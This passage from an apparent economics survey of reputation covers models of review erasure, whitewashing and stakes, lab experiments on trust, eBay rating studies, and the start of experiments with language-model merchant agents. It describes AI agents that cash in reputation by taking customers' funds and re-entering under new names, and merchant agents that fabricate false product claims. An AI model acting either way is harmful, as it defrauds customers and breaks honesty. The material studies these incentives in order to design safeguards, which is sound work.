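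Customers, however, will not be satisfied with such a short record. Because opportunistic firms erase bad reviews, a clean record is poor evidence of honesty, and customers have to judge a firm mainly by the length of its record. If firms last 10,000 periods on average, only about 2 per cent of honest firms have fewer than 220 reviews at any given time. If nine firms in ten are honest and all the opportunistic ones have short records, only 16 per cent of the firms with short records are honest. The ability to erase reviews also harms honest newcomers, because they look like old firms that have deleted most of their history.

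Pei shows that when firms live long enough, some opportunistic firms must reveal themselves by leaving a bad review in place. This improves the reputation of firms whose records are still clean. But a firm that reveals itself earns about 1 from then on, so it does this only if keeping a clean record would earn it hardly more. In every equilibrium, an opportunistic firm's payoff at the start is therefore close to 1, even if such firms are rare.

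A firm that builds a long enough record can earn more than its commitment payoff of 2, so firms still have a reason to build one. The payoff at the start is low because customers take a long time to trust a firm.

In the previous section, ratings that hide part of the record helped, but the platform controlled what customers saw. Pei also lets honest firms commit to revealing only part of their history, such as half of their good reviews. When firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm still cannot earn more than it would if customers saw no records. In the product-choice game, that limit is close to 1 if fewer than half of all firms are honest.

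### Names that the firm can replace

A firm that cannot erase a bad record may be able to abandon it and return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) cites them for the point that reputation disciplines behaviour less when identities are easy to replace.

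Suppose customers in the product-choice game can see past effort and buy the expensive product from any firm with no lapse on its record. If new names are free, a firm can slack, earn 3, change its name and slack again. To prevent this, customers must treat a new name worse than an established one. For example, they could buy only the cheap product during a new firm's first two periods, so that every new firm earns 1 instead of 2 in each. A firm that slacks then gains 1 today and loses δ + δ² later, which is not worthwhile for any δ above 0.62.

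Customers cannot tell a newcomer from a returning cheat, so every newcomer has to go through this probation. If it works, nobody cheats, so only honest firms ever go through it. It must cost them at least as much as a firm would profit from cheating once. If cheating once gained the firm 10 instead of 1, probation for a firm with δ = 0.99 would have to last eleven periods.

This requirement still holds when behaviour is observed with noise. In the running example, a firm is deterred from slacking only if a bad outcome loses it at least 2 in future business. Since a firm can always exchange a bad record for a new name, a new name must be worth at least 2 less than a name in good standing. Firms that were only unlucky will also change their names if their old names are worth less than new ones.

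### When a reputation becomes worth stealing from

In the models so far, the gain from a lapse is constant, but a better reputation often brings in more business and therefore more to steal. Gatta and colleagues model this problem. Their model applies to any market with replaceable identities, but they focus on AI agents that find work and receive payment through blockchain systems, where anyone can create a new identity cheaply. Researchers have measured manipulation in the registries of such systems, as discussed later.

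Here reputation means a rating score, F, between 0 and 1. A second number, M, also between 0 and 1, measures the maturity of the record, meaning how much recent evidence supports the score. In each period, an agent that stays honest chooses a quality of service q, and the two numbers change as follows:

new F = (1 − λ)F + λs(q)

new M = (1 − ρ)M + ρσ(F, M)

Here s(q) is the feedback that quality q receives, and σ(F, M) is how much new evidence the agent's current business generates. The weights λ and ρ determine how fast the score and the maturity change.

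Customers entrust the agent with a volume of business v(F, M), which grows with both numbers and is zero if either is zero. In the paper's numerical examples, v is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a score of 0.9 handles a volume of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1 and 0.9 if its maturity is 0.9.

While it is honest, an agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume and pays for the quality it provides. It can instead cash in by taking a share θ > f of the volume, then pay a cost R to re-enter the market with a low score and a thin record.

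The comparison is simplest in the limiting case where scores and maturity hardly change. Quality then has no effect on future business, so the agent spends nothing on it. Staying honest forever is worth fv/(1 − δ) in total. If V₀ is the value of a new identity, reputation alone keeps the agent honest when

fv/(1 − δ) ≥ θv − R + δV₀.

As v grows, the left side rises by f/(1 − δ) per unit of volume and the right side by θ. If θ exceeds f/(1 − δ), a better reputation makes the agent more tempted to cheat, so customers are safest with agents whose reputations are modest.

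Gatta and colleagues use a fee of 0.06, a share θ of 0.7 and a re-entry cost of 0.05. A new identity starts with a score and a maturity of 0.01. With δ = 0.9, future fees are worth 0.6 per unit of volume, less than the 0.7 the agent could take. The table applies the formula to the two agents described above, which have the same score.

| | Thin record: stay honest | Thin record: cash in | Mature record: stay honest | Mature record: cash in |
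|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.540 | 0.585 |
| δ = 0.9, free re-entry | 0.180 | 0.273 | 0.540 | 0.693 |
| δ = 0.95 | 0.360 | 0.171 | 1.080 | 0.591 |

In the first row, the agent with the thin record stays honest and the one with the mature record cheats. Behaviour switches at a volume of about 0.45. If re-entry is free, both agents cheat and keep cheating under every new name. With δ = 0.95, future fees are worth 1.2 per unit of volume, and both agents stay honest.

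The limiting case may understate the gain from cheating, because in it a new identity never grows. Suppose instead that a new identity earned nothing for a while and then recovered all the old business. Even with δ = 0.95, the agent with the mature record would gain by cheating if the recovery took 15 periods or fewer. Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer and found that the formula is accurate when scores change slowly. When scores change faster, temptation no longer rises steadily with reputation.

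Customers can be worse off when a cheating agent keeps its identity than when it starts again under a new name. If nobody links the theft to the agent's record, the agent can keep its identity and lose very little. With λ = 0.001, even a theft that earns the worst possible feedback lowers a score of 0.9 only to 0.8991. In the full solutions, cheating is generally profitable in more situations when the agent can keep its old identity than when it has to take a new one. A market therefore needs some way to detect serious misconduct and cancel the reputation of the identity responsible.

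The model's weak point is that customers entrust more business to an agent with a better record even when that record makes the agent more likely to steal. Customers who understood the agent's incentives, like those in most of the earlier models, would limit how much they entrusted to any one agent. With δ = 0.9, a cap of 0.4 on volume would keep every agent in this example honest. The result is better read as a warning about markets that allocate work by score alone.

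### What a stake adds and costs

The market can also require the agent to post a stake, a deposit it forfeits if it cheats. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the stake is a fraction k of the volume, and locking it up costs the agent a per unit per period, because it could have used the money elsewhere. An honest agent now earns (f − ak)v per period before paying for quality, and a cheating agent gets (θ − k)v − R.

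With a stake of 10 per cent, a locking cost of 0.03 and δ = 0.9, the agent with the mature record can now get 0.513 by staying honest and 0.495 by cheating, so it stays honest. Its net fee falls by 5 per cent, from 0.06 to 0.057. A stake of about 8 per cent is enough to keep every agent honest in this example. Without reputation, the stake would have to be about 61 per cent to make cheating unprofitable, and locking up that much would take about 30 per cent of the fee. Reputation can therefore greatly reduce the stake required, even when it is not enough by itself.

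If a is larger than 1 − δ, raising the stake reduces the value of honest work by more than it reduces the profit from theft, at least for agents with a large volume of business. Gatta and colleagues prove that in the limiting case this never makes an honest agent start cheating, as long as a is smaller than the fee. They leave open the case where the cost of locking up the stake exceeds the fee. A higher stake also never raises, and may lower, the quality an honest agent chooses to provide, because future business is worth less to the agent. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, held in assets that earn a return or have few other uses while the market holds them.

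Someone must also decide when the agent forfeits its stake, which is often harder for low effort than for theft. In the running example, a deposit deters slacking only if the firm forfeits at least 2 after every bad outcome, so bad luck costs a hard-working firm as much as it does in the best equilibrium without a deposit. But the forfeited money can go to the customer, who should then be willing to pay more. And as long as the firm has to keep posting the deposit, the deterrent does not weaken over time, even if customers are certain that the firm is normal.

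## Laboratory experiments with people

The models so far assume that players calculate without error and expect others to do the same. Economists have paid volunteers to play simplified versions of these games to see what people actually do. The volunteers build reputations, and others respond to them, but many of the models' more detailed predictions fail. The experiments provide much more evidence about how reputations begin than about how they fade.

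### The lending game

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested the 1982 theory with a lending game. One borrower meets eight lenders in turn. Each lender decides whether to lend, and if the loan is made, the borrower decides whether to repay or default. Everyone sees what happened in earlier rounds. Most borrowers earn more by defaulting, but Camerer and Weigelt gave a known fraction of them payoffs that made repayment more profitable. These trustworthy borrowers represent the commitment type, and the others are normal.

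Schmidt's doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994), reanalyses the data and gives the payoffs for the sessions in which 33 per cent of borrowers were trustworthy. The payoffs are in an experimental currency that participants exchanged for dollars.

| | Lender | Normal borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Default | −100 | 150 |

A lender who expects repayment with probability r earns 40r − 100(1 − r) on average from a loan, which is at least 10 if r is at least 11/14, or about 79 per cent. If all borrowers were normal and everyone knew it, Selten's backward reasoning would rule out lending in any of the eight rounds.

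When some borrowers are trustworthy, the equilibrium can be found by working backwards from round 8. A normal borrower always defaults in that round, so the lender lends only if the borrower's reputation is at least 79 per cent. In round 7, a normal borrower with a lower reputation repays just often enough that a repayment raises it to 79 per cent. The round 7 lender therefore lends only if the reputation is already at least 79 per cent of 79 per cent, or 62 per cent. The same calculation gives minimums of 49 per cent for round 6, 38 per cent for round 5 and 30 per cent for round 4.

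A borrower who starts at 33 per cent can therefore repay for certain in the first three rounds and still get a loan in round 4. After that, he has to default some of the time, because repayment improves his reputation only if lenders think a normal borrower might have defaulted. The first row of the table shows how often a normal borrower with a loan should default in each round.

| Initial reputation | Rounds 1–3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
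|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0% | 20% | 35% | 42% | 56% | 100% |
| 44% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 42% | 56% | 100% |

From round 5, lenders who have just seen a repayment should lend 64 per cent of the time. A normal borrower gains 90 by defaulting now instead of repaying, and a loan in the next round is worth 140 more to him than being refused. He is indifferent between repaying and defaulting if repaying gives him a 90/140 chance of that loan, or about 64 per cent.

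Camerer and Weigelt found that participants who had played the eight-round game many times behaved roughly as in this equilibrium. Borrowers repaid in the early rounds and defaulted more often towards the end, although they kept repaying for longer, and more often, than in the equilibrium. According to Schmidt, lending also often matched the theory, but lenders occasionally lent to borrowers who had already defaulted. That would be a mistake in the equilibrium, because a default proves that the borrower is normal.

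### The beliefs people bring with them

Camerer and Weigelt suggested that defaults came late because lenders arrived with their own belief about borrowers, a "homemade" prior. Lenders' behaviour made sense if they expected 17 per cent of normal borrowers to act as though they were trustworthy. In the sessions described above, this expectation raises a borrower's initial reputation from 33 to 44 per cent, which delays the first defaults by one round (second row of the table).

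They got almost the same figure from sessions in which 10 per cent of borrowers were trustworthy. They then ran sessions with no trustworthy borrowers, and a figure of about 17 per cent again fitted best. This helps answer the complaint that commitment types are an arbitrary assumption. People seem to suspect that some others will be honest against their own interest, even when nobody has given them a reason to think so.

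The exact size of the homemade belief is less certain. Schmidt points out that Camerer and Weigelt calculated it from a single round, the first in which borrowers defaulted in significant numbers. He estimated it again from all the decisions, treating some share of them as random errors. For the sessions without trustworthy borrowers, the standard theory predicts no loans, and it fitted the data best when he treated every decision as random. Allowing for homemade beliefs reduced the share of random decisions to 48 per cent in the first third of the data and 19 per cent in the last third, so participants also seem to have learned with practice. But the size of the homemade belief that fitted best varied between versions of the experiment.

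Lenders' beliefs about borrowers may have been correct. Schmidt also tried a model in which as many normal borrowers behaved like trustworthy ones as lenders expected. In the last third of the data, this model fitted slightly better than one with homemade beliefs alone, both in the sessions without trustworthy borrowers and in those with 10 per cent.

### When the payoffs and the players change

A theory can match one set of results by luck, so a better test is to change the game and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. Schmidt describes how John Neral and Jack Ochs did this in 1992. They first used Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, then reduced what a normal borrower earns by defaulting.

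Oddly, the theory predicts that if a normal borrower's payoff from defaulting falls, lenders should lend less, but his chance of defaulting should stay the same. That chance has to keep lenders indifferent between lending and refusing, and their payoffs have not changed. If the payoff from defaulting fell from 150 to 100, for example, a borrower would gain only 40 by defaulting, and getting the next loan would be worth 90 more to him than being refused. A 44 per cent chance of that loan would then be enough to keep him indifferent between repaying and defaulting, instead of 64 per cent.

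Neral and Ochs found that both predictions failed, and Schmidt notes that homemade beliefs cannot explain the failure. The equilibrium correctly predicts the broad pattern of early honesty and later defaults, but the experiment casts doubt on its requirement that people randomise at rates that depend only on the other side's payoffs.

A direct comparison is difficult because Neral and Ochs also changed the game to six rounds and paired each borrower with the same lender throughout. Schmidt suggests that a returning lender might want a reputation too, for example as someone who lends until the first default.

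*Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* uses chain-store and buyer-seller games to compare reputation builders who face one long-lived counterpart with those who face a series of short-lived ones. Long-lived counterparts challenge the reputation builder significantly more often, although in theory the two cases should not differ. The paper attributes the difference to reputation builders being more predictable than the equilibrium requires, which makes their past behaviour more informative. A long-lived counterpart can use what a challenge reveals in later rounds, whereas a one-time counterpart who challenges bears the cost while others benefit.

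In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) had participants play the chain-store game, with one monopolist facing a different entrant in each of eight rounds. Weak monopolists, who would earn more in any single round by sharing the market, frequently fought every early entrant, even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. As Selten had suspected of sensible people, the participants did not follow his backward reasoning. But Jung and colleagues also rejected several predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model and found important departures from more general versions of it. According to Schmidt, adding homemade beliefs would not explain these departures either.

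Brandts and Figueras (1997), in *An Exploration of Reputation Formation in Experimental Games*, varied the length of the game and the initial probability of a trustworthy type. In the lending game above, extra rounds should only lengthen the honest phase. If the initial probability is 33 per cent, normal borrowers should start to default five rounds from the end, whether the game has eight rounds or eighty.

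### Teaching instead of signalling

People may build reputations without anyone updating beliefs by Bayes' rule. Lenders may lend more after loans have worked out well, and a borrower who notices this can repay early loans to teach them to keep lending. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tests this idea on 28 sessions of eight-round lending and entry games, with about 25,000 decisions. In its model, short-lived players learn from experience. Some long-lived players exploit this learning, while others always behave honestly or aggressively. The researchers took the share of players who always behave that way from a separate experiment in which people played the game only once, so they did not have to infer it from the repeated game.

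*A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, by Chong, Camerer and Ho, compares a teaching model with an equilibrium model in which players make mistakes. The teaching model also allows for long-lived players who do not look ahead. Most players were sophisticated by its estimates, and they became more so with experience. It fitted modestly better than the equilibrium model, and both predicted behaviour far better than chance. The small difference in fit suggests that these data cannot settle whether people infer a player's type from a good record or merely get used to trusting the player.

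### Noise between two long-lived players

In the lending and chain-store experiments, participants saw past actions exactly. Schmidt worked out how the lending game should change if they did not trust what they saw, for example because a repayment might have been lost in the post. In his model, a random choice replaces a player's own with a small probability, and nobody else can tell when this has happened.

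A single default then no longer destroys a good reputation. But a normal borrower with a very good reputation is also no longer certain to repay, because lenders who were sure that he meant to repay would attribute a default to chance, and he would exploit this. Cripps and colleagues use the same reasoning in their argument about fading reputations. Too much noise ends reputation building. With the payoffs above, a normal borrower no longer repays in round 7 once chance determines more than about 29 per cent of decisions, because even a lender who intends to make the last loan will too often fail to make it.

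Schmidt fitted this model to Camerer and Weigelt's data, in which any errors were the participants' own. It fitted worse than homemade beliefs did in the sessions where 10 per cent or none of the borrowers were trustworthy. He also tried a version in which some normal borrowers really behaved like trustworthy ones and lenders expected this. That version fitted some parts of the data better than homemade beliefs alone, and other parts worse.

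In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and added noise by sometimes switching an intended move to the opposite one. The experiment tests reputation theory only indirectly, because both players were long-lived and the experimenters planted no commitment types, but it does show how people judge a record that might reflect bad luck.

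Participants cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, and in those games cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a first defection, and many were also forgiving.

To see why leniency helps, suppose that one intended cooperation in ten goes wrong. A player who retaliates after every defection will wrongly punish a cooperative partner in about one round in ten, whereas one who waits for two defections in a row will do so in about one in a hundred. However, a partner can then defect in every other round and mostly escape punishment. Making sensible allowances for bad luck therefore also lets people get away with deliberate lapses, which is why reputations fade in the theory. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* page, part of an online atlas of replications,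 lists one attempt to replicate the study, which was made in 2016 and succeeded.

In a further experiment, reported in *It's the Thought that Counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber kept the noise but let players see what their partners had meant to do. Cooperation rose to about the level found in games without noise. Most participants responded only to intentions, and their strategies were simpler than when they could see only outcomes. Noise therefore seems to reduce cooperation mainly by hiding the other player's choice. A record of an agent's choices as well as its results could prevent much of that reduction, as long as people could trust the record.

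### Does a bad reputation appear?

The honest mechanic in the previous section loses all his business because he wants to look good. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is reputation good or bad?*, looked for this effect in a game between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones, where reputation could either help or harm the long-lived player. They varied whether the short-lived players could see the long-lived player's past choices.

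Reputation was seldom harmful, and its benefits were weaker than the theory predicts. When protecting their reputation conflicted with concern for the other person, participants usually acted on that concern. This could matter in the mechanic example, where the mechanic does an unnecessary tune-up only if his later profits outweigh what he loses today by doing the wrong repair. If he loses 2, his discount factor must be above 0.75. If he minded harming the customer so much that the loss was 8, it would have to be above 0.9. A sufficiently patient mechanic would still do the tune-up, so the experiment does not refute the theorem, but it suggests that the problem is less common among people than the theory implies.

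### Why laboratories can hardly test decay

A laboratory session is long enough for a reputation to form. It can accommodate the limits given earlier on the number of distrustful customers, which are six when effort is visible and 27 on average when it is observed with noise. Participants also have time to learn the game. Camerer and Weigelt could repeat their eight-round game dozens of times and concentrate on the last two thirds of the data.

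Ninety repetitions of the eight-round game add up to 720 rounds of play, but they do not produce a long record, because each borrower's reputation lasts only until the next game begins. Borrowers default more often towards the end of a game because it is about to finish. This would happen without any noise, so it is not the decay that Cripps and colleagues describe.

In the earlier example of slow decay, the reputation of a firm that slacks in 5 per cent of periods takes about 1,350 periods on average to fall from 90 to 10 per cent. After 60 rounds, it would typically be down only to about 88 per cent, and chance could easily leave it anywhere between 80 and 93 per cent.

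Running the game for longer creates another difficulty. A known last round brings back the end-of-game effect, so experimenters often end the game at random, which also gives players a reason to discount the future. With a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round, the discount factor is 0.99 and the game lasts 100 rounds on average. The chance that it lasts at least 1,350 rounds is about one in 780,000. Participants would face the right incentives, but almost none would reach the period in which their reputations should have faded.

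Even a reputation that lasted that long would be hard to interpret, because some participants may be honest whatever the payoffs, and the theorem predicts that such people keep their reputations. An experimenter, like a customer, cannot tell from a spotless record whether a player is one of these people or a normal player who has not lapsed yet. Having the same participants also play the game just once, when a reputation has no future value, would help to tell them apart.

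## Records of sellers in online markets

A seller on eBay can complete thousands of sales under one name, far more than the rounds in a laboratory session, and eBay publishes the ratings that buyers leave. Buyers usually pay before they receive the goods, so the seller may be tempted to exaggerate the quality or send them late. In the early 2000s, a buyer could rate each purchase as positive, neutral or negative. Every listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one. Economists who study eBay often call this score the seller's reputation.

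### What an established name is worth

Comparing the prices of sellers with good and bad scores can mislead, because sellers with good scores may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster or stock better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues avoided this problem in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, who had a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating, sorted vintage postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots. A random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. The two lots went on sale in different weeks at the same starting price, and he gave every buyer the same service.

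The dealer sold 63 per cent of the lots under his usual name and 56 per cent under the new ones. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, resting on 198 usable pairs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from just below zero to about 18 per cent. Some of the difference may also come from past customers, who could rely on their own experience of the dealer rather than his score. They made up 24 per cent of bidders on the established name's lots and 11 per cent on the new names' lots.

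The premium shows how buyers respond to a record, but not whether the record makes a seller behave better, because this dealer behaved equally well under every name. A record can deter cheating only if buyers also pay less after a bad rating.

A smaller experiment suggests that buyers may have ignored negative ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names, left one or two negative ratings for each, and had the dealer sell 35 more matched pairs. He sold 14 lots under the names with negative ratings and 16 under the names without, and neither sales nor prices differed significantly.

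Buyers had good reason to care about a seller's earlier bad ratings. Resnick and colleagues cite eBay sales from one day in 1999 by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers with no earlier neutral or negative rating got one in 0.7 per cent of sales (21 of 2,948), while those with exactly one got another in 2.5 per cent (7 of 280). Resnick and colleagues think the most likely reason their experiment detected no effect is that most buyers looked only at the score in the listing, which a single negative rating hardly changes. But 35 pairs may also be too few to detect a small effect, and buyers may have distrusted the planted complaints, which were vague and came from accounts with no ratings of their own.

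### What the first negative rating does

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found a much larger effect in ordinary trading. They followed the same eBay sellers over time and compared each seller's sales before and after a negative rating. Weekly sales grew by 5 per cent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. Over ten weeks, 100 weekly sales would grow to 163 at the first rate or fall to 43 at the second. Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage.

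Bayes' rule can explain why the first complaint matters most in a market where complaints are rare. Suppose a reliable seller gets a negative rating in one sale in 1,000 and an unreliable one in one sale in 50, and buyers are 90 per cent sure that a seller is reliable. The first negative rating divides the odds that he is reliable by 20 and lowers his reputation from 90 to 31 per cent. A second lowers it to 2 per cent, a smaller drop because he has less reputation to lose. He would need about 156 sales without a complaint to make up for a single negative rating. In the restaurant example, where bad meals are common, a firm with the same initial reputation would lose more from the second bad meal than from the first.

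The contrast with the planted ratings may be due to what buyers could see. In 2003 eBay began to display the percentage of positive ratings beside the score. According to Resnick and colleagues, an early version of Cabral and Hortaçsu's paper found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after this change. Sales may also fall after a complaint because the seller lists fewer items, either because he is discouraged or because he is already planning to stop. A fall in sales is therefore weaker evidence of buyers' distrust than a fall in the price of matched goods.

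In that early version, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004) gave a theoretical reason why later complaints arrive faster. In their model, a seller's first negative rating lowers both his reputation and his effort, so more buyers have cause to complain. The restaurant with the star similarly stops working hard just after a bad meal.

Other explanations fit the same data. Buyers may feel freer to complain when they see that someone else has. A bad supplier or an illness could cause several complaints in a row without any change in the seller's incentives. Poor sellers are also overrepresented among those with two negative ratings, which matters unless the comparison is between the same sellers' first and second complaints.

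### Why ratings get worse before a seller leaves

Cabral and Hortaçsu found that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave eBay, and that just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

The sudden rise in bad outcomes at the end of a seller's career looks like sellers exploiting a reputation they no longer need. A seller who has decided to leave can take a last round of payments and send poor goods, much as borrowers in the lending game defaulted more often in the final rounds. The pattern fits less well with cycles of building and exploiting trust, in which a seller who has let his record slip stays to repair it. It also differs from the slow decay described by Cripps and colleagues, in which customers would see somewhat more bad outcomes throughout a normal seller's career, and these need not rise suddenly at the end.

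However, the causation could run the other way, with bad ratings driving sellers out. Suppose a seller always works equally hard and gets a negative rating in 1 per cent of sales. He quits with a probability of 10 per cent after each negative rating and 0.1 per cent after any other sale. About half of such sellers quit immediately after a negative rating, so across all these sellers, nearly 6 per cent of the last ten sales get negative ratings, even though no seller reduced his effort.

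The pattern could also arise if a seller runs out of money and cannot post what he has sold, or if eBay removes sellers who attract complaints. Some sellers who seem to leave may have only changed their names, which Cabral and Hortaçsu's 2004 model allows for.

A better test would use sellers who leave for reasons unrelated to their ratings. If ratings worsened before planned retirements but not before sudden deaths, the likely cause would be that retiring sellers knew they would soon have no use for a good record. But ordinary sales records do not include why sellers left or when they decided to leave.

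### Buyers who do not complain

All of these studies use ratings as evidence of how sales went. In data cited by Resnick and colleagues, about half of eBay buyers left a rating, and sellers received a negative one 1 per cent of the time. In a 2015 study by Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, cited in *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), the median eBay seller had 100 per cent positive ratings and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2 per cent. Nosko and Tadelis also found that buyers were less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than a good one.

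Ratings can hide a large difference in service when most dissatisfied buyers say nothing. Suppose 60 per cent of satisfied buyers leave a positive rating, only 5 per cent of dissatisfied buyers leave a negative one, and the rest leave no rating. A seller who disappoints one buyer in ten then has 99.1 per cent positive ratings, and one who disappoints two in ten has 98.0 per cent. A buyer comparing these percentages would hardly notice that the second seller disappoints twice as many buyers.

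A platform that knows each seller's total sales can compare sellers better by using the share of all sales that received a positive rating. That share is 54 per cent for the first seller and 48 per cent for the second. Sellers could respond by pressing satisfied customers for ratings, and the measure is unfair to sellers whose customers rarely leave ratings.

### Ratings that rise faster than satisfaction

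Buyers who do leave ratings may also become more generous over time. Filippas and colleagues studied a large online labour market where employers buy remote work, such as programming and graphic design, and rate the workers from one to five stars. Between 2007 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85 stars, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Average ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces, including one for short-term home rentals.

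Better work could explain part of the increase in ratings, so Filippas and colleagues looked for other evidence of how satisfied employers were. They trained a statistical model to predict star ratings from the text of early comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments became more favourable, but much less so than the ratings. They attribute more than half of the increase over six years to lower standards. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put this share at 35 to 45 per cent or more. As an example of the lower standards, employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

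The platform had also begun asking employers for a private rating that it would not show to workers or other employers. In private, about 15 per cent said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4 per cent publicly gave three stars or less. Among those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent gave at least four stars in public. Over nine months in 2014 and 2015, average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same contracts rose slightly.

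Filippas and colleagues conclude from a change of policy that employers inflated their ratings because they did not want to harm workers' prospects, rather than because they feared retaliation. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings in batches, so that a worker could not tell which employer had given which rating. Employers had little to fear from an angry worker, yet their ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of their written comments changed little. As more workers get five stars, a four-star rating does more harm, so employers become more reluctant to give one, and this pushes the average up further.

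Inflated ratings can still be useful. According to figures from Filippas and colleagues, employers who would definitely hire the worker again gave a top rating (more than 4.75 stars) 96 per cent of the time, and those who would definitely not gave one 16 per cent of the time. Only about one top rating in twenty came from an employer who would probably or definitely not rehire the worker, compared with more than half of lower ratings. Employers who knew this could treat anything below a top rating as a warning, but they could no longer use the rest of the scale to tell good workers from excellent ones.

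Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, are more optimistic about eBay. They built a model in which what buyers have already learned about a seller affects whether they leave a rating, and fitted it to eBay data. In their model, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. Nobody can check this figure against the sellers' true types, so it depends on the model being right about why some buyers leave no rating. Even if the model is right, identifying good sellers quickly does not by itself give them a lasting reason to stay good.

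If language models draft polite comments for everyone, written comments could become weaker evidence of what buyers thought. Comments helped Filippas and colleagues detect rating inflation because employers had chosen the words themselves. Fake reviews are a separate danger, and a greater one on sites where anyone can post. The online labour market limits them by accepting ratings only after a completed contract and giving more weight to larger projects, so a cheat would need to stage real payments as well as generate text.

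### What the platform does

A platform's protections may do as much as ratings to make sellers in an online market behave well. When Resnick and colleagues ran their experiment, eBay pursued fraud but imposed no other penalties, and few buyers used escrow services, which hold back payment until the buyer accepts the goods. Anyone could register again and start with a score of zero. Buyers therefore had to rely heavily on a seller's record, so the 8.1 per cent premium is a poor guide to the value of a record on a platform with stronger protection.

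Refunds can reduce the premium that buyers pay to established sellers without any change in sellers' conduct. Suppose buyers lose the full $15 price in 10 per cent of purchases from new sellers and 2 per cent of purchases from established ones. A buyer should then be willing to pay $1.20 more to an established seller. If the platform refunds 80 per cent of any loss, the difference falls to 24 cents. But sellers may take more care if the platform makes them pay for the refunds. A researcher who looked only at prices would conclude that reputation had become less important, and might miss an improvement in service.

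Identity checks make ratings more effective by making it harder for a seller to replace a bad record with a new name. Exclusion instead takes away all of a seller's future income on the platform, whatever buyers believe about him, so the threat of it, like that of forfeiting a deposit, does not weaken as buyers become surer of his type. But if a platform uses ratings to decide whom to exclude, a seller may protect his rating because he fears exclusion, the loss of buyers' trust, or both.

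Policy changes can help separate these effects, but they often change the ratings too. In May 2008, for example, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. A later increase in complaints could mean that service had got worse or that buyers were less afraid to complain. To measure the effect of refunds alone, a platform would have to vary them at random among comparable sellers while keeping the rating system the same.

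### Hidden effort and type

Even an accurate record of complaints does not show how much care a seller takes. Suppose one seller is always careful but has an unavoidable accident in 1 per cent of sales, and each accident leads to a complaint. Another never has accidents but is careless in 5 per cent of sales, and one careless sale in five leads to a complaint. Both have complaints in 1 per cent of sales. Researchers could distinguish them by buying from both and inspecting the goods, or by getting their packing and posting records.

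A seller's type is even harder to identify, because it includes what he would do in situations that have not arisen. A dealer who has sent a thousand $15 lots of postcards exactly as described may be honest no matter how much he could gain by cheating, or he may never have had a sale worth cheating on. His record gives a buyer good reason to expect the next lot of postcards to arrive, but much less reason to trust him to deliver a $1,600 guitar.

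## Controlled experiments with language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, like those behind chatbots, reads written instructions (the prompt) and decides what to do. Researchers can start the same model from the same point thousands of times and change only the consequences of a bad record, whereas they can't restart the postcard dealer's career with a guitar to sell. They can also give the agent information that a human seller would keep private, such as its true chance of success.

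Controlled experiments let researchers check whether language-model agents behave like the normal type in the theory, which knows how its conduct affects its record and correctly predicts how others will respond. Economists made these assumptions about firms and people, and they may not hold for language models.

### Merchants that lose stars after complaints

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace using the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. In each round, a merchant agent sees some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, then writes its own listing. The researchers have the full list of true attributes, so they can check every claim the merchant adds. They define fabrication as the share of these added claims that are false.

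The simulated platform sees only complaints. If H is the share of buyers who have been misled, the complaint rate is

D = p₁H + p₀(1 − H) + random noise,

where p₁ is the chance that a misled buyer complains and p₀ the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. H rises with fabrication and also with the merchant's rating, because highly rated merchants reach more buyers. Suppose half of misled buyers complain and 5 per cent of satisfied ones do. An honest merchant then gets complaints from 5 per cent of buyers, and a merchant that misleads 40 per cent of them gets complaints from 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 23 per cent.

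Reputation here means a rating score r between 0 and 1, which the merchant sees as a number of stars. The rating recovers a little each round and falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

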